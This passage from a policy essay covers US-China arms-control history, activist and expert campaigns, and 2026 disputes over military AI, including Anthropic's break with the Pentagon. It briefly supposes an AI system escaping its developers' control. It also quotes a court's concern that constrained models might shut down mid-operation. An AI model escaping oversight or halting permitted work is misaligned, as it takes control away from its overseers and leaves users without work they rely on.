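Six cases are too few to separate these influences, but they suggest that clear wording and visible behavior are not enough to make a promise hold. The 2014 rules had both, and Chinese pilots still flew dangerously for two years. Threats have worked better. Beijing changed its behavior on missile exports, and probably on hacking, when it faced sanctions that it could still avoid or have lifted. The effect faded when Washington punished China for other reasons or stopped paying attention.

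Disputes over Taiwan disrupt meetings more than they undermine promises. China can quickly cancel a meeting as a public protest and easily restore it a year later. It gains nothing by announcing that it will steal trade secrets or aim missiles at American cities, so promises not to do either tend to be broken quietly or to last without being tested.

### What this means for the AI incident channel

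The AI incident channel announced in September most resembles the maritime agreement of 1998. It lets officials talk but, as far as the public texts show, doesn't require them to report anything. Its place in the trade talks may protect it, because the contacts China canceled in August 2022 included military, climate and counternarcotics talks but not trade talks. But a new dispute over tariffs or chip exports could interrupt the channel even if relations over Taiwan were calm.

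A trade channel would also be of little use to a naval officer whose drone had just hit a Chinese ship. That situation would fall under the separate memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries agreed to conclude "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). After the November meetings in Washington and Shanghai, neither side announced that the memorandum had been signed, and the official accounts of those meetings do not mention AI or uncrewed vessels.

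In 2001 and 2023 the telephones worked, but Chinese officials would not or could not speak, so better equipment would not solve the problem. The two governments could agree that a duty officer must acknowledge any AI alert within, say, 30 minutes, using a short factual message that their leaders had approved in advance. The officer could then reply without accepting blame or waiting for the leadership to choose a position.

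Penalties are harder to design. If China ignored an alert, the United States could stop sending its own, but both countries benefit when either warns the other about an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. Threatening to withhold something China wants from the wider AI dialogue would be more useful, though the United States would have to restore it once China started answering alerts again.

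*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Weekly test calls would build that habit, and each side could easily record whether the other answered. If Beijing stopped answering the tests after an arms sale to Taiwan, American officials would at least know not to count on the line in a crisis.

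## How campaigns and experts helped bring about earlier treaties

Presidents and officials worked out most US-China security promises among themselves. Several multilateral treaties began when scientists, doctors or campaigners asked for limits that governments did not yet want. Their influence is hard to measure, because governments rarely admit to giving in to pressure and often had their own reasons to agree.

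*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, studies scientists and doctors who worked across the Cold War divide. He found that outsiders had trouble reaching anyone powerful in the Soviet Union, but that those who did could change policy quickly. In the United States, outsiders easily got a hearing, but many other people could then block their proposals. In 1986, for example, a Soviet physicist close to Mikhail Gorbachev arranged for American scientists to set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site during a Soviet halt in testing. The sensors weakened the argument that Moscow would never allow monitoring on its own soil, but the United States kept testing.

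*Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019), a history of talks between American and Chinese scientists, notes that Evangelista also found such groups did best when politics at home and abroad already favored them. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause 2014) gives more detailed conditions. Campaigns need officials who are unsure what policy to follow, an issue that people can be persuaded to see differently, plenty of resources, and well-placed partners.

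### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, and one of the crew died that September. Over the next few years, the chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures against nuclear testing from more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St. Louis measured radioactive strontium in children's baby teeth. In November 1961 women in dozens of American cities marched against testing.

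According to Wang, President Eisenhower's science advisers recommended a test ban in 1958 for a different reason, which was that it would freeze the American lead in warhead design. One adviser, Herbert York, objected that scientists had no special expertise in arms control. Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, replied that nobody else did either. Eisenhower accepted the recommendation, and American, Soviet and British scientists met in Geneva and agreed on how to police a ban.

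New test data soon exposed loopholes in their plan. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who led the American experts in a second round of talks in 1959, came to think that the attempt to separate science from politics had failed. Whenever the two sides disagreed, Soviet scientists said verification would be easy and American scientists said it would be hard, as their governments wanted. In 1960 the advisers told Eisenhower that the United States would have to make "a purely political decision".

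The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and historians generally credit it to John F. Kennedy's and Nikita Khrushchev's rethinking of the Cold War. Kennedy also hoped to keep China from getting nuclear weapons. Both militaries gave up little, because the treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The United States carried out more than twice as many nuclear tests after 1963 as before.

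Still, the outsiders affected what the treaty covered and how easily Kennedy could win support for it. It mostly banned the tests that spread the fallout people feared, although underground tests, which it allowed, were also the hardest to detect. The ban on tests in space drew heavily on the 1959 talks, according to Panofsky. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and antinuclear campaigner, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and then helped organize public support for the treaty, which the Senate approved 80 to 19. Public interest faded once the fallout stopped, and the arms race continued with underground tests.

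### Meselson, Nixon and germ weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, worked for the US arms control agency in the summer of 1963. On a visit to the Army's germ warfare center, he heard that biological weapons were attractive because they were cheap. Meselson concluded instead that a country with nuclear weapons had no interest in making mass killing cheaper.

Meselson knew Henry Kissinger from Harvard, and he sent Kissinger papers on the subject after Nixon ordered a policy review in 1969. Nixon renounced biological weapons that November, opening the way to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

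Meselson's advice came at a good time. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968, apparently from nerve gas, and Congress was asking questions. Critics of the Vietnam War were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides there, so a gesture toward peace would help Nixon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of biological weapons, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird did not. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

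Nixon might therefore have given up the weapons without Meselson, though perhaps later or less completely. Meselson's main contribution was an argument acceptable to a president who cared about American power.

Equally distinguished advisers had failed to stop the hydrogen bomb 20 years earlier. In October 1949 a committee led by Robert Oppenheimer recommended against a crash program to build it. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", according to Wang. President Truman went ahead with the program within months. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and Truman had no better weapon to rely on if Moscow built a hydrogen bomb first.

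### Blinding lasers, 1995

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The Red Cross then brought together doctors, psychologists, lawyers and weapons experts at four meetings between 1989 and 1991. It made its case mainly to governments rather than to the public, explaining that the lasers would blind a soldier instantly, that no treatment or artificial replacement could restore his sight, and that his country would have to support him for life.

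In 1995 Human Rights Watch publicized American laser programs. The Pentagon had opposed a ban, but it then adopted a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Some governments wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding by any laser. The United States insisted on a narrower rule, and the protocol adopted that October bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness.

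The ban may instead have succeeded because armies did not need blinding lasers. They wanted lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage enemy sensors, and the protocol allows these uses even if they accidentally blind someone. The United States also had much to lose if cheap lasers could blind its pilots.

But indifference was only part of the reason governments accepted the protocol banning blinding lasers. The Pentagon canceled a rifle-mounted laser in 1995, and a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser meant to injure soldiers' eyes. China joined the protocol in 1998. The Red Cross had persuaded governments to ban the weapons while the market was still small and before their armies came to depend on them.

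### The landmine treaty of 1997

Landmines were harder to ban because armies had used them for generations. Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and more than a thousand eventually joined. They published hospital records and photographs of people who had lost legs, many of whom were farmers and children hurt long after a war had ended.

In a 1998 study, the political scientist Richard Price argued that campaigners against landmines changed what governments considered acceptable. They tied their demand to an old rule against weapons that strike soldiers and civilians alike, which Price calls "grafting". They also reversed the burden of proof, so that governments had to explain why they still needed mines.

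When a CCW conference agreed only on weak restrictions on landmines in 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW. Delegates could decide by a two-thirds vote, so no major power had a veto. Jody Williams, who led the campaign for a ban, counts 121 countries that signed the treaty in December 1997. In Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, she credits the treaty to cooperation between civil society and small and middle-sized powers.

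That alliance did not win over the United States or China. President Bill Clinton had called for the eventual elimination of landmines in 1994, and retired American generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly supported a ban. But the Joint Chiefs wanted mines to slow a North Korean invasion. The other governments refused to make an exception for Korea, and the United States did not sign the treaty. China, which has long land borders, took no part in the negotiations.

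Skeptics can say that the mine ban treaty attracted countries that no longer needed mines. After the Cold War, most European armies had stopped preparing for a Soviet invasion. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty. The United States hasn't joined it but hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991, which suggests that the stigma against them had some effect. But in November 2024 President Joe Biden agreed to send them to Ukraine.

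### Why autonomous weapons are a harder target

The campaign against autonomous weapons at first borrowed heavily from the landmine campaign, including the argument that the weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this objection would no longer apply if engineers built a machine that could tell the difference. They prefer to argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

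In 2021 the two scholars compared the campaign with the earlier ones on lasers and mines. They found that the campaigners were good at raising awareness and building coalitions, but that the issue itself was a poor fit for the old methods:

- **No distinct object.** Anyone can recognize a landmine. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and a drone may use it for one task and not another.
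- **No typical injury.** Mines tear off legs and lasers blind. A person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a drone under remote control, so photographs of victims cannot make the case.
- **A distracting name.** "Killer robots" gets attention but sounds like science fiction, which lets governments say that it is too early for rules.

They proposed demanding a positive duty to keep weapons under human control rather than a ban on a category of weapons. They also advised against leaving the CCW, because at the time only 30 of its members supported a ban and no influential country was leading the effort. They suggested trying to replace its consensus rule with majority voting.

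Campaigners against autonomous weapons have been more patient with the CCW than their predecessors were. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left after one failed review conference. The November 2026 conference was the third to disappoint opponents of autonomous weapons. Support has grown a great deal since 2021, which weakens the case for staying.

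The dignity argument may persuade voters more than commanders, because it gives an admiral planning for a war over Taiwan no military reason to do without autonomous drones. Meselson's argument persuaded Nixon because it was about American advantage.

### Weapons scientists in Beijing

Chinese citizens could not organize an independent campaign against nuclear tests. The pressure for a test ban came from abroad, and physicists had the most sustained contact with China's weapons designers.

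In 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, a leader of China's bomb project, for a report on the new test ban. Zhu titled it "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". In May 1988 Panofsky, who had been helping China build a particle collider, visited Beijing and proposed regular arms control talks with the US National Academy of Sciences. About 30 Chinese scientists and analysts came to hear him, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. Zhu, the person Panofsky most needed to meet, did not attend. But the Chinese American physicist T. D. Lee, a friend of both men, arranged a lunch, and Zhu promised to do his best to help.

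According to Wang, the authorities closely supervised what followed. Zhu needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. During the first formal talks that October, the Chinese participants reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested what they should ask and say next. The Americans kept their own government informed and promised not to use the talks for publicity. In 1991 Zhu became chairman of a permanent Chinese group for the talks and started training students in the physics of arms control.

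China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, after finishing its last series of tests in July. Richard Garwin, a physicist who took part in the talks for decades, counts the signature among their achievements. Panofsky made the narrower claim that the talks had probably helped persuade China to give up the right to use nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as excavation, which it had wanted to keep. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had argued with Panofsky about this, later gave up the idea too, but said he did so because he was worried about pollution, not because Panofsky had persuaded him.

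The timing suggests that the talks don't deserve most of the credit. According to *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (Lewis 2004), two leading Chinese weapons scientists concluded in 1986 that Washington and Moscow might soon accept a test ban, since they had little left to learn from testing. The scientists asked the Communist Party's Central Committee to speed up China's own tests so that China could finish a smaller warhead in time. The committee approved the plan two years before Panofsky's visit. Chinese scientists then used what they knew about American intentions to win approval for a second burst of testing in 1992, so contact with foreigners may have helped China prepare for the ban as well as accept it.

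Alastair Iain Johnston, a leading scholar of Chinese arms control policy, has described how international negotiations helped create a community of arms control specialists in China. He argues that Chinese leaders signed the test ban largely because they cared about other countries' praise and criticism. Signing had a military disadvantage, since American intelligence believed that China would need more tests to build lighter, more efficient warheads.

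Lewis disputes this explanation. If Beijing had only wanted to avoid criticism, it could have announced a halt to testing without accepting inspectors. Instead it signed the treaty, after nearly walking out over the frequency of inspections. Lewis thinks Chinese leaders wanted a treaty that would also restrain countries such as India, and saw little value in further testing because they believed a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. This account fits the timing of the tests better, but concern for its reputation may still explain why China kept to its 1996 deadline. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, according to The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*.

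### Persuading a great power that wants the weapon

None of these efforts made the United States or China give up a weapon that its commanders considered essential. Campaigners and experts had more success when a limit left most of the military value in place. The partial test ban still allowed Kennedy to test underground, and the ban on blinding lasers allowed the Pentagon to keep its other lasers. The landmine campaign demanded a ban without exceptions, which made the rule clear but kept the United States from joining.

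Public alarm helped most when people felt personally threatened, as they did by fallout from nuclear tests. Few Americans expect an autonomous drone to attack them, so a similar movement is more likely to form around nuclear launch decisions or advanced AI in general. Expert advice worked best when the president's staff already trusted the experts and the advice served a goal the president already had. A crisis that frightened both governments, like the Cuban missile crisis, did more than public alarm or expert advice. Campaigners cannot arrange such a crisis, so the most they can do is have a workable proposal ready in case one happens.

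Pressure from other countries has sometimes swayed China's top leaders. According to Wang, Deng Xiaoping gave up atmospheric nuclear tests in 1986 under international pressure, overruling the managers of the weapons program. He gave up little, because China had not carried out such a test since 1980. Deng was powerful enough to settle these questions personally. A study of China's neutron bomb published by National Defense University Press (2015) found that weapons decisions had since become more institutional, though factions could still influence them. Outsiders may now have to persuade more offices than Panofsky did, although Xi has again concentrated power in one leader's hands.

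Private talks between scientists were the other way to reach governments, and they depended on official permission. The talks reached people who designed weapons and advised the leadership, which no public campaign in China could have done. The Chinese participants explained their government's policy but did not openly question it.

Either government could also shut such contacts down. The killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 interrupted the academy's talks for two years. A separate collaboration between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ended in 1999, after a congressional report accused China of stealing nuclear secrets.

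An equivalent effort on military AI would need Chinese participants who build or test the systems and can report to the Central Military Commission. It would also need an American who has something to offer them. The Chinese listened to Panofsky because he had helped them build a collider, but an American engineer who gave a Chinese military laboratory similar help with AI today could break US export laws.

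## Who is lobbying on military AI today, and with what effect

The most serious attempt in 2026 to limit how the American military uses AI came from Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier. It refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and it lost the Pentagon's business. Campaigners, technology workers, some members of Congress and unofficial diplomats also want limits. Arms makers and AI companies with military contracts oppose them, as do the many people in Washington who believe that any limit helps China.

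### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon

The Defense Department began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept later sued to obtain the contract paperwork. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

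The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company asked how the military was using Claude, according to press reports summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). American forces had reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials worried that Anthropic might object to some missions and asked all their AI suppliers to permit use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to relax its usage policy, with two exceptions.

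*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026) defends the exceptions with two arguments. On surveillance, Anthropic's chief executive said the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he said today's models are "simply not reliable enough". He added that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help make them reliable. His objection to these weapons would therefore lapse if they became reliable enough, whereas the Red Cross would still oppose a machine that targets people.

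The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use. According to DW, its spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed over whether a supplier could write those limits into a contract. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's last offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

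On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told the Pentagon to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He gave the department six months to remove Claude. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. But the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The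 Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier does not become a supply chain risk under the law by openly insisting on its own limits, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

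The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it can't order contractors to cut unrelated ties with Anthropic unless a higher court reverses Lin's ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

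On September 10 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of classified work had shifted from Anthropic's models to other companies', and that the Maven targeting system had switched months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, more than five weeks after the six-month deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It also won some customers. According to The Decoder, Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store after the break.

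### Can company terms stand in for a treaty?

OpenAI says it has a similar red line. Its statement, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract is weaker, because it permits all lawful purposes and forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The blogger drew337494 quotes the clause in *Perfectly Transparent* and describes it as "not-quite prohibiting" such uses.

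The criticism is fair because the Pentagon writes the policy that the clause refers to, and Trump has ordered the Pentagon to revise it. The Congressional Research Service explains that even under the current directive, a commander can exercise enough human judgment by assessing an area and deciding to send a weapon that then operates autonomously.

A technical limit in the same agreement may matter more. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, not on devices that a drone could carry, and runs its own software to monitor for breaches of its red lines. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data center. OpenAI can also observe how its models are used far more closely than a Chinese inspector could. But the cloud rule does not restrict software that proposes targets to an officer. And if OpenAI found a violation, its strongest response would be to cut off service,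 the outcome the appeals court majority feared from Anthropic's restrictions.

Company terms are also easy to avoid if a customer can buy from a competitor. Luke Barnes of New York University, quoted by Hiebert, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". If all four companies had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use weaker models. Some of their employees wanted something similar. OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned, but both companies kept working with the Pentagon.

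Opponents of supplier limits also object that nobody elected the suppliers. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a supplier that takes the business and then keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good argument against letting companies set military policy, but it does not count against a treaty, which an elected government would negotiate and the Senate would approve.

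Terms of use have even less effect on a foreign army. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Meta's license prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it in China. Days after the report, Meta opened Llama to the US military. A company's terms can delay an army's use of a product, but they give neither Washington nor Beijing any assurance about the other's military use of AI.

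### Campaigners and technology workers

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in 2013, wants new international law to ensure human control over the use of force. It asks supporters to sign petitions, donate and contact politicians, and it runs a youth network and an art contest. Most of its influence comes from working with sympathetic governments at the UN. It helped build the majorities of more than 150 states there, but in Geneva in November it could not get a mandate for a binding treaty.

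The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 2014, has focused more on scientists and public opinion. In 2015 it published an open letter, signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its 2017 film *Slaughterbots* showed tiny drones hunting students, and a 2023 film depicted AI in military command systems helping to start a war between the United States and China. The institute has had substantial funding, including a 2021 gift of tokens from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin that it valued at about $665 million.

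In 2018 the institute persuaded more than 160 organizations, including Google's AI company DeepMind, to pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. That same year, thousands of Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, the program that later grew into the Pentagon's main targeting system, and about a dozen resigned in protest. Google let its Maven contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons.

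The protest changed Google's behavior for several years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, above all Palantir. Google dropped its promise in February 2025 and signed its $200 million contract five months later. Workers had more leverage in 2018, when skilled AI engineers were scarcer and Google sold little to the military. Google has since fired dozens of employees for protests over its cloud contract with Israel.

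### Contracts, lobbying and elections

American lobbying disclosures show how much a company spends in total, but rarely how much it spends on a single subject. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Both totals include lobbying on other subjects, such as copyright and electricity, so the amount either company spent to influence military policy is unclear. The totals are also small compared with the contracts at stake. In 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

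Access to officials probably matters more than these sums. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Palantir's technology chief and OpenAI's product chief. Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel gave about $15 million to support the 2022 Senate campaign of JD Vance, who is now vice president. None of this proves that a donation or an Army commission changed a decision. Hegseth's strategy would appeal to officials who already want more autonomous weapons even if no company lobbied.

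Election spending is much larger, but most of it concerns the regulation of AI companies rather than military AI. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It favors light regulation and opposes strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. A senator elected with either side's help would have reason to support it on AI regulation, but not necessarily on a treaty.

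These companies invoke China in almost every argument they make. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. When Google abandoned its weapons promise, two of its executives wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". In Anthropic's statement refusing the Pentagon's terms, Amodei also wrote of the need "to defeat our autocratic adversaries" and said that the company had given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

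The argument is persuasive for chip exports, where the policy is meant to protect a US lead. It is less persuasive for limits on use, which the United States could accept without losing its lead. Politicians who say only that America must win rarely make this distinction.

### Slowing AI and limiting armies

Some of the pressure that newspapers describe as resistance to an AI arms race has little to do with weapons. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help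 build the next one.

These proposals concern how companies develop new models. Like the draft agreement to halt the most capable AI, they would leave armies free to use autonomous drones.

The campaigns to slow AI development and to restrict its military use share some supporters and could help each other. A slower pace would give diplomats more time to agree on military rules, and inspectors for one agreement could develop methods useful for the other. But a treaty that tried to do both would face the opponents of each. An admiral might accept a rule on nuclear launch but reject any slowdown of American AI, while Amodei wants a slowdown but thinks autonomous weapons may one day be essential.

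### Congress and nuclear launch

Members of Congress have made the most progress on the narrowest question, human control of nuclear launches. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, with allies from both parties, introduced bills to bar federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but the bills did not pass.

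A milder text became law in December 2024 as section 1638 of the annual defense act. The section makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. It covers more than the Lima statement because it also mentions how commanders confirm that an order is genuine. But it only states policy, and it sets no penalty and no limit on spending. The ban that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would be much firmer if it became law.

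On conventional weapons, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, and must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of April 2026 Congress had passed no law on the military's use of AI models or on how reliable those models must be.

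These reports could help a treaty indirectly, because senators who know what the military has deployed can judge what it would lose under a limit. The nuclear provisions could help more directly. If American law already required a human decision, the president could offer Beijing a binding version of the Lima statement without asking the Pentagon to give up anything.

### What the public thinks

Most people say they dislike autonomous weapons, but the issue decides few elections. The best-known poll, which Ipsos conducted for Stop Killer Robots at the end of 2020, surveyed almost 19,000 people in 28 countries. Ipsos told respondents that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones that people control, and then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Sixty-one percent were opposed, including majorities in both the United States and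 China, and 21 percent were in favor.

The Chinese figure may not reflect national opinion, because Ipsos polled online and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population. Ipsos also didn't raise the possibility that an enemy already had the weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that American opposition weakened when respondents learned that other countries were developing autonomous weapons, or that the weapons would protect American troops.

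Companies and officials who talk about China are therefore using an effective argument. Campaigners could respond by asking about a treaty that limits both countries, which neither survey did.

### Did unofficial talks lead to Lima?

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run the longest-standing Track II dialogue on military AI. Its first leaders were John Allen, then president of Brookings and a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Fu Ying of Tsinghua, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

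MacCarthy and Schonander write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) that these talks "helped lay the groundwork" for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. They cite no document or official for this. They also describe the meeting as focused on military applications, although the two governments' summaries covered AI risks much more broadly. The claim is plausible because the participants had spent years learning what the other side meant by basic terms, but the Geneva meeting did not produce even a joint statement.

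The link to Lima is even weaker, and MacCarthy and Schonander do not claim one. The United States had adopted the principle in 2022 and then pressed China to join it, so American officials did not need the idea from Tsinghua or Brookings. The dialogue may have helped on the Chinese side by letting experts who advise the government examine the principle before their leaders had to take a position. Other unofficial visitors made the same case. Henry Kissinger met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, and that October he and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison wrote an essay urging the two governments to begin talks on AI arms control.

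Unless a memoir or released record shows that a paper from the dialogue reached Xi's staff, the safest conclusion is that the dialogue made agreement easier but did not cause it. The dialogue has continued when official talks stopped, and in 2026 it produced a joint report on the dangers of terrorists and other nonstate groups using AI.

### Who can speak up in China

Chinese experts can warn about military AI as long as they do not openly challenge their own government's programs. In July 2023 Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that humans must always remain responsible for final decisions on nuclear weapons. Beijing had not yet made that promise with Washington, so Zeng went slightly beyond official policy without contradicting it. Writers in Chinese military journals who worry about unreliable systems present them as a problem for the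 army to solve, which makes the criticism acceptable and probably more useful to commanders.

Chinese companies have little room to oppose their government on military AI. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Communist Party has committees inside most large firms. A Chinese developer that sued the defense ministry over a blacklisting would have little hope of winning. Commercial firms also stand to make money from military work. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2025 that most of the organizations winning Chinese military AI contracts were newer suppliers without declared state ownership.

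Chinese firms do make promises to foreign customers. In October 2022 Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots. In a May 2024 exercise in Cambodia, Chinese soldiers used a rifle-carrying robot dog that observers identified as a Unitree model. The company said it did not sell to the military. That may be true, since anyone can buy the robots and add a gun, but the pledge made no difference to the army.

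### Do campaigns restrain only democracies?

Critics of the campaigns say that protest works only where it is legal. American workers can make Google drop a contract and an American company can refuse the Pentagon, but nobody in China can do the equivalent. If such pressure succeeded, the United States would have weaker weapons and China would give up nothing in return.

The imbalance is real, but it has had little military effect so far. Maven continued after Google left, and the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months while fighting a war. American budgets for autonomous weapons have grown greatly despite thirteen years of campaigning. The charge would be much stronger if a campaign stopped the United States from fielding drones it needed to defend Taiwan.

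Stop Killer Robots can also answer that it wants a treaty that binds every country that joins, and that it lobbies governments in the UN, where China has to explain its votes. This answer is only partly adequate, because China's position on autonomous weapons has moved only slightly, and a treaty China declined to join would leave the imbalance in place.

The critics' charge applies differently to each demand. A worker who refuses to build any American autonomous weapon is asking for a one-sided limit, whatever the worker hopes China will do. Campaigners ask Congress to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, which would protect Americans even if China did the opposite. For conventional weapons, they could ask for limits that take effect only when China accepts the same ones. That would take away their opponents' best argument, but it would also let Beijing decide when American restraint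 begins.
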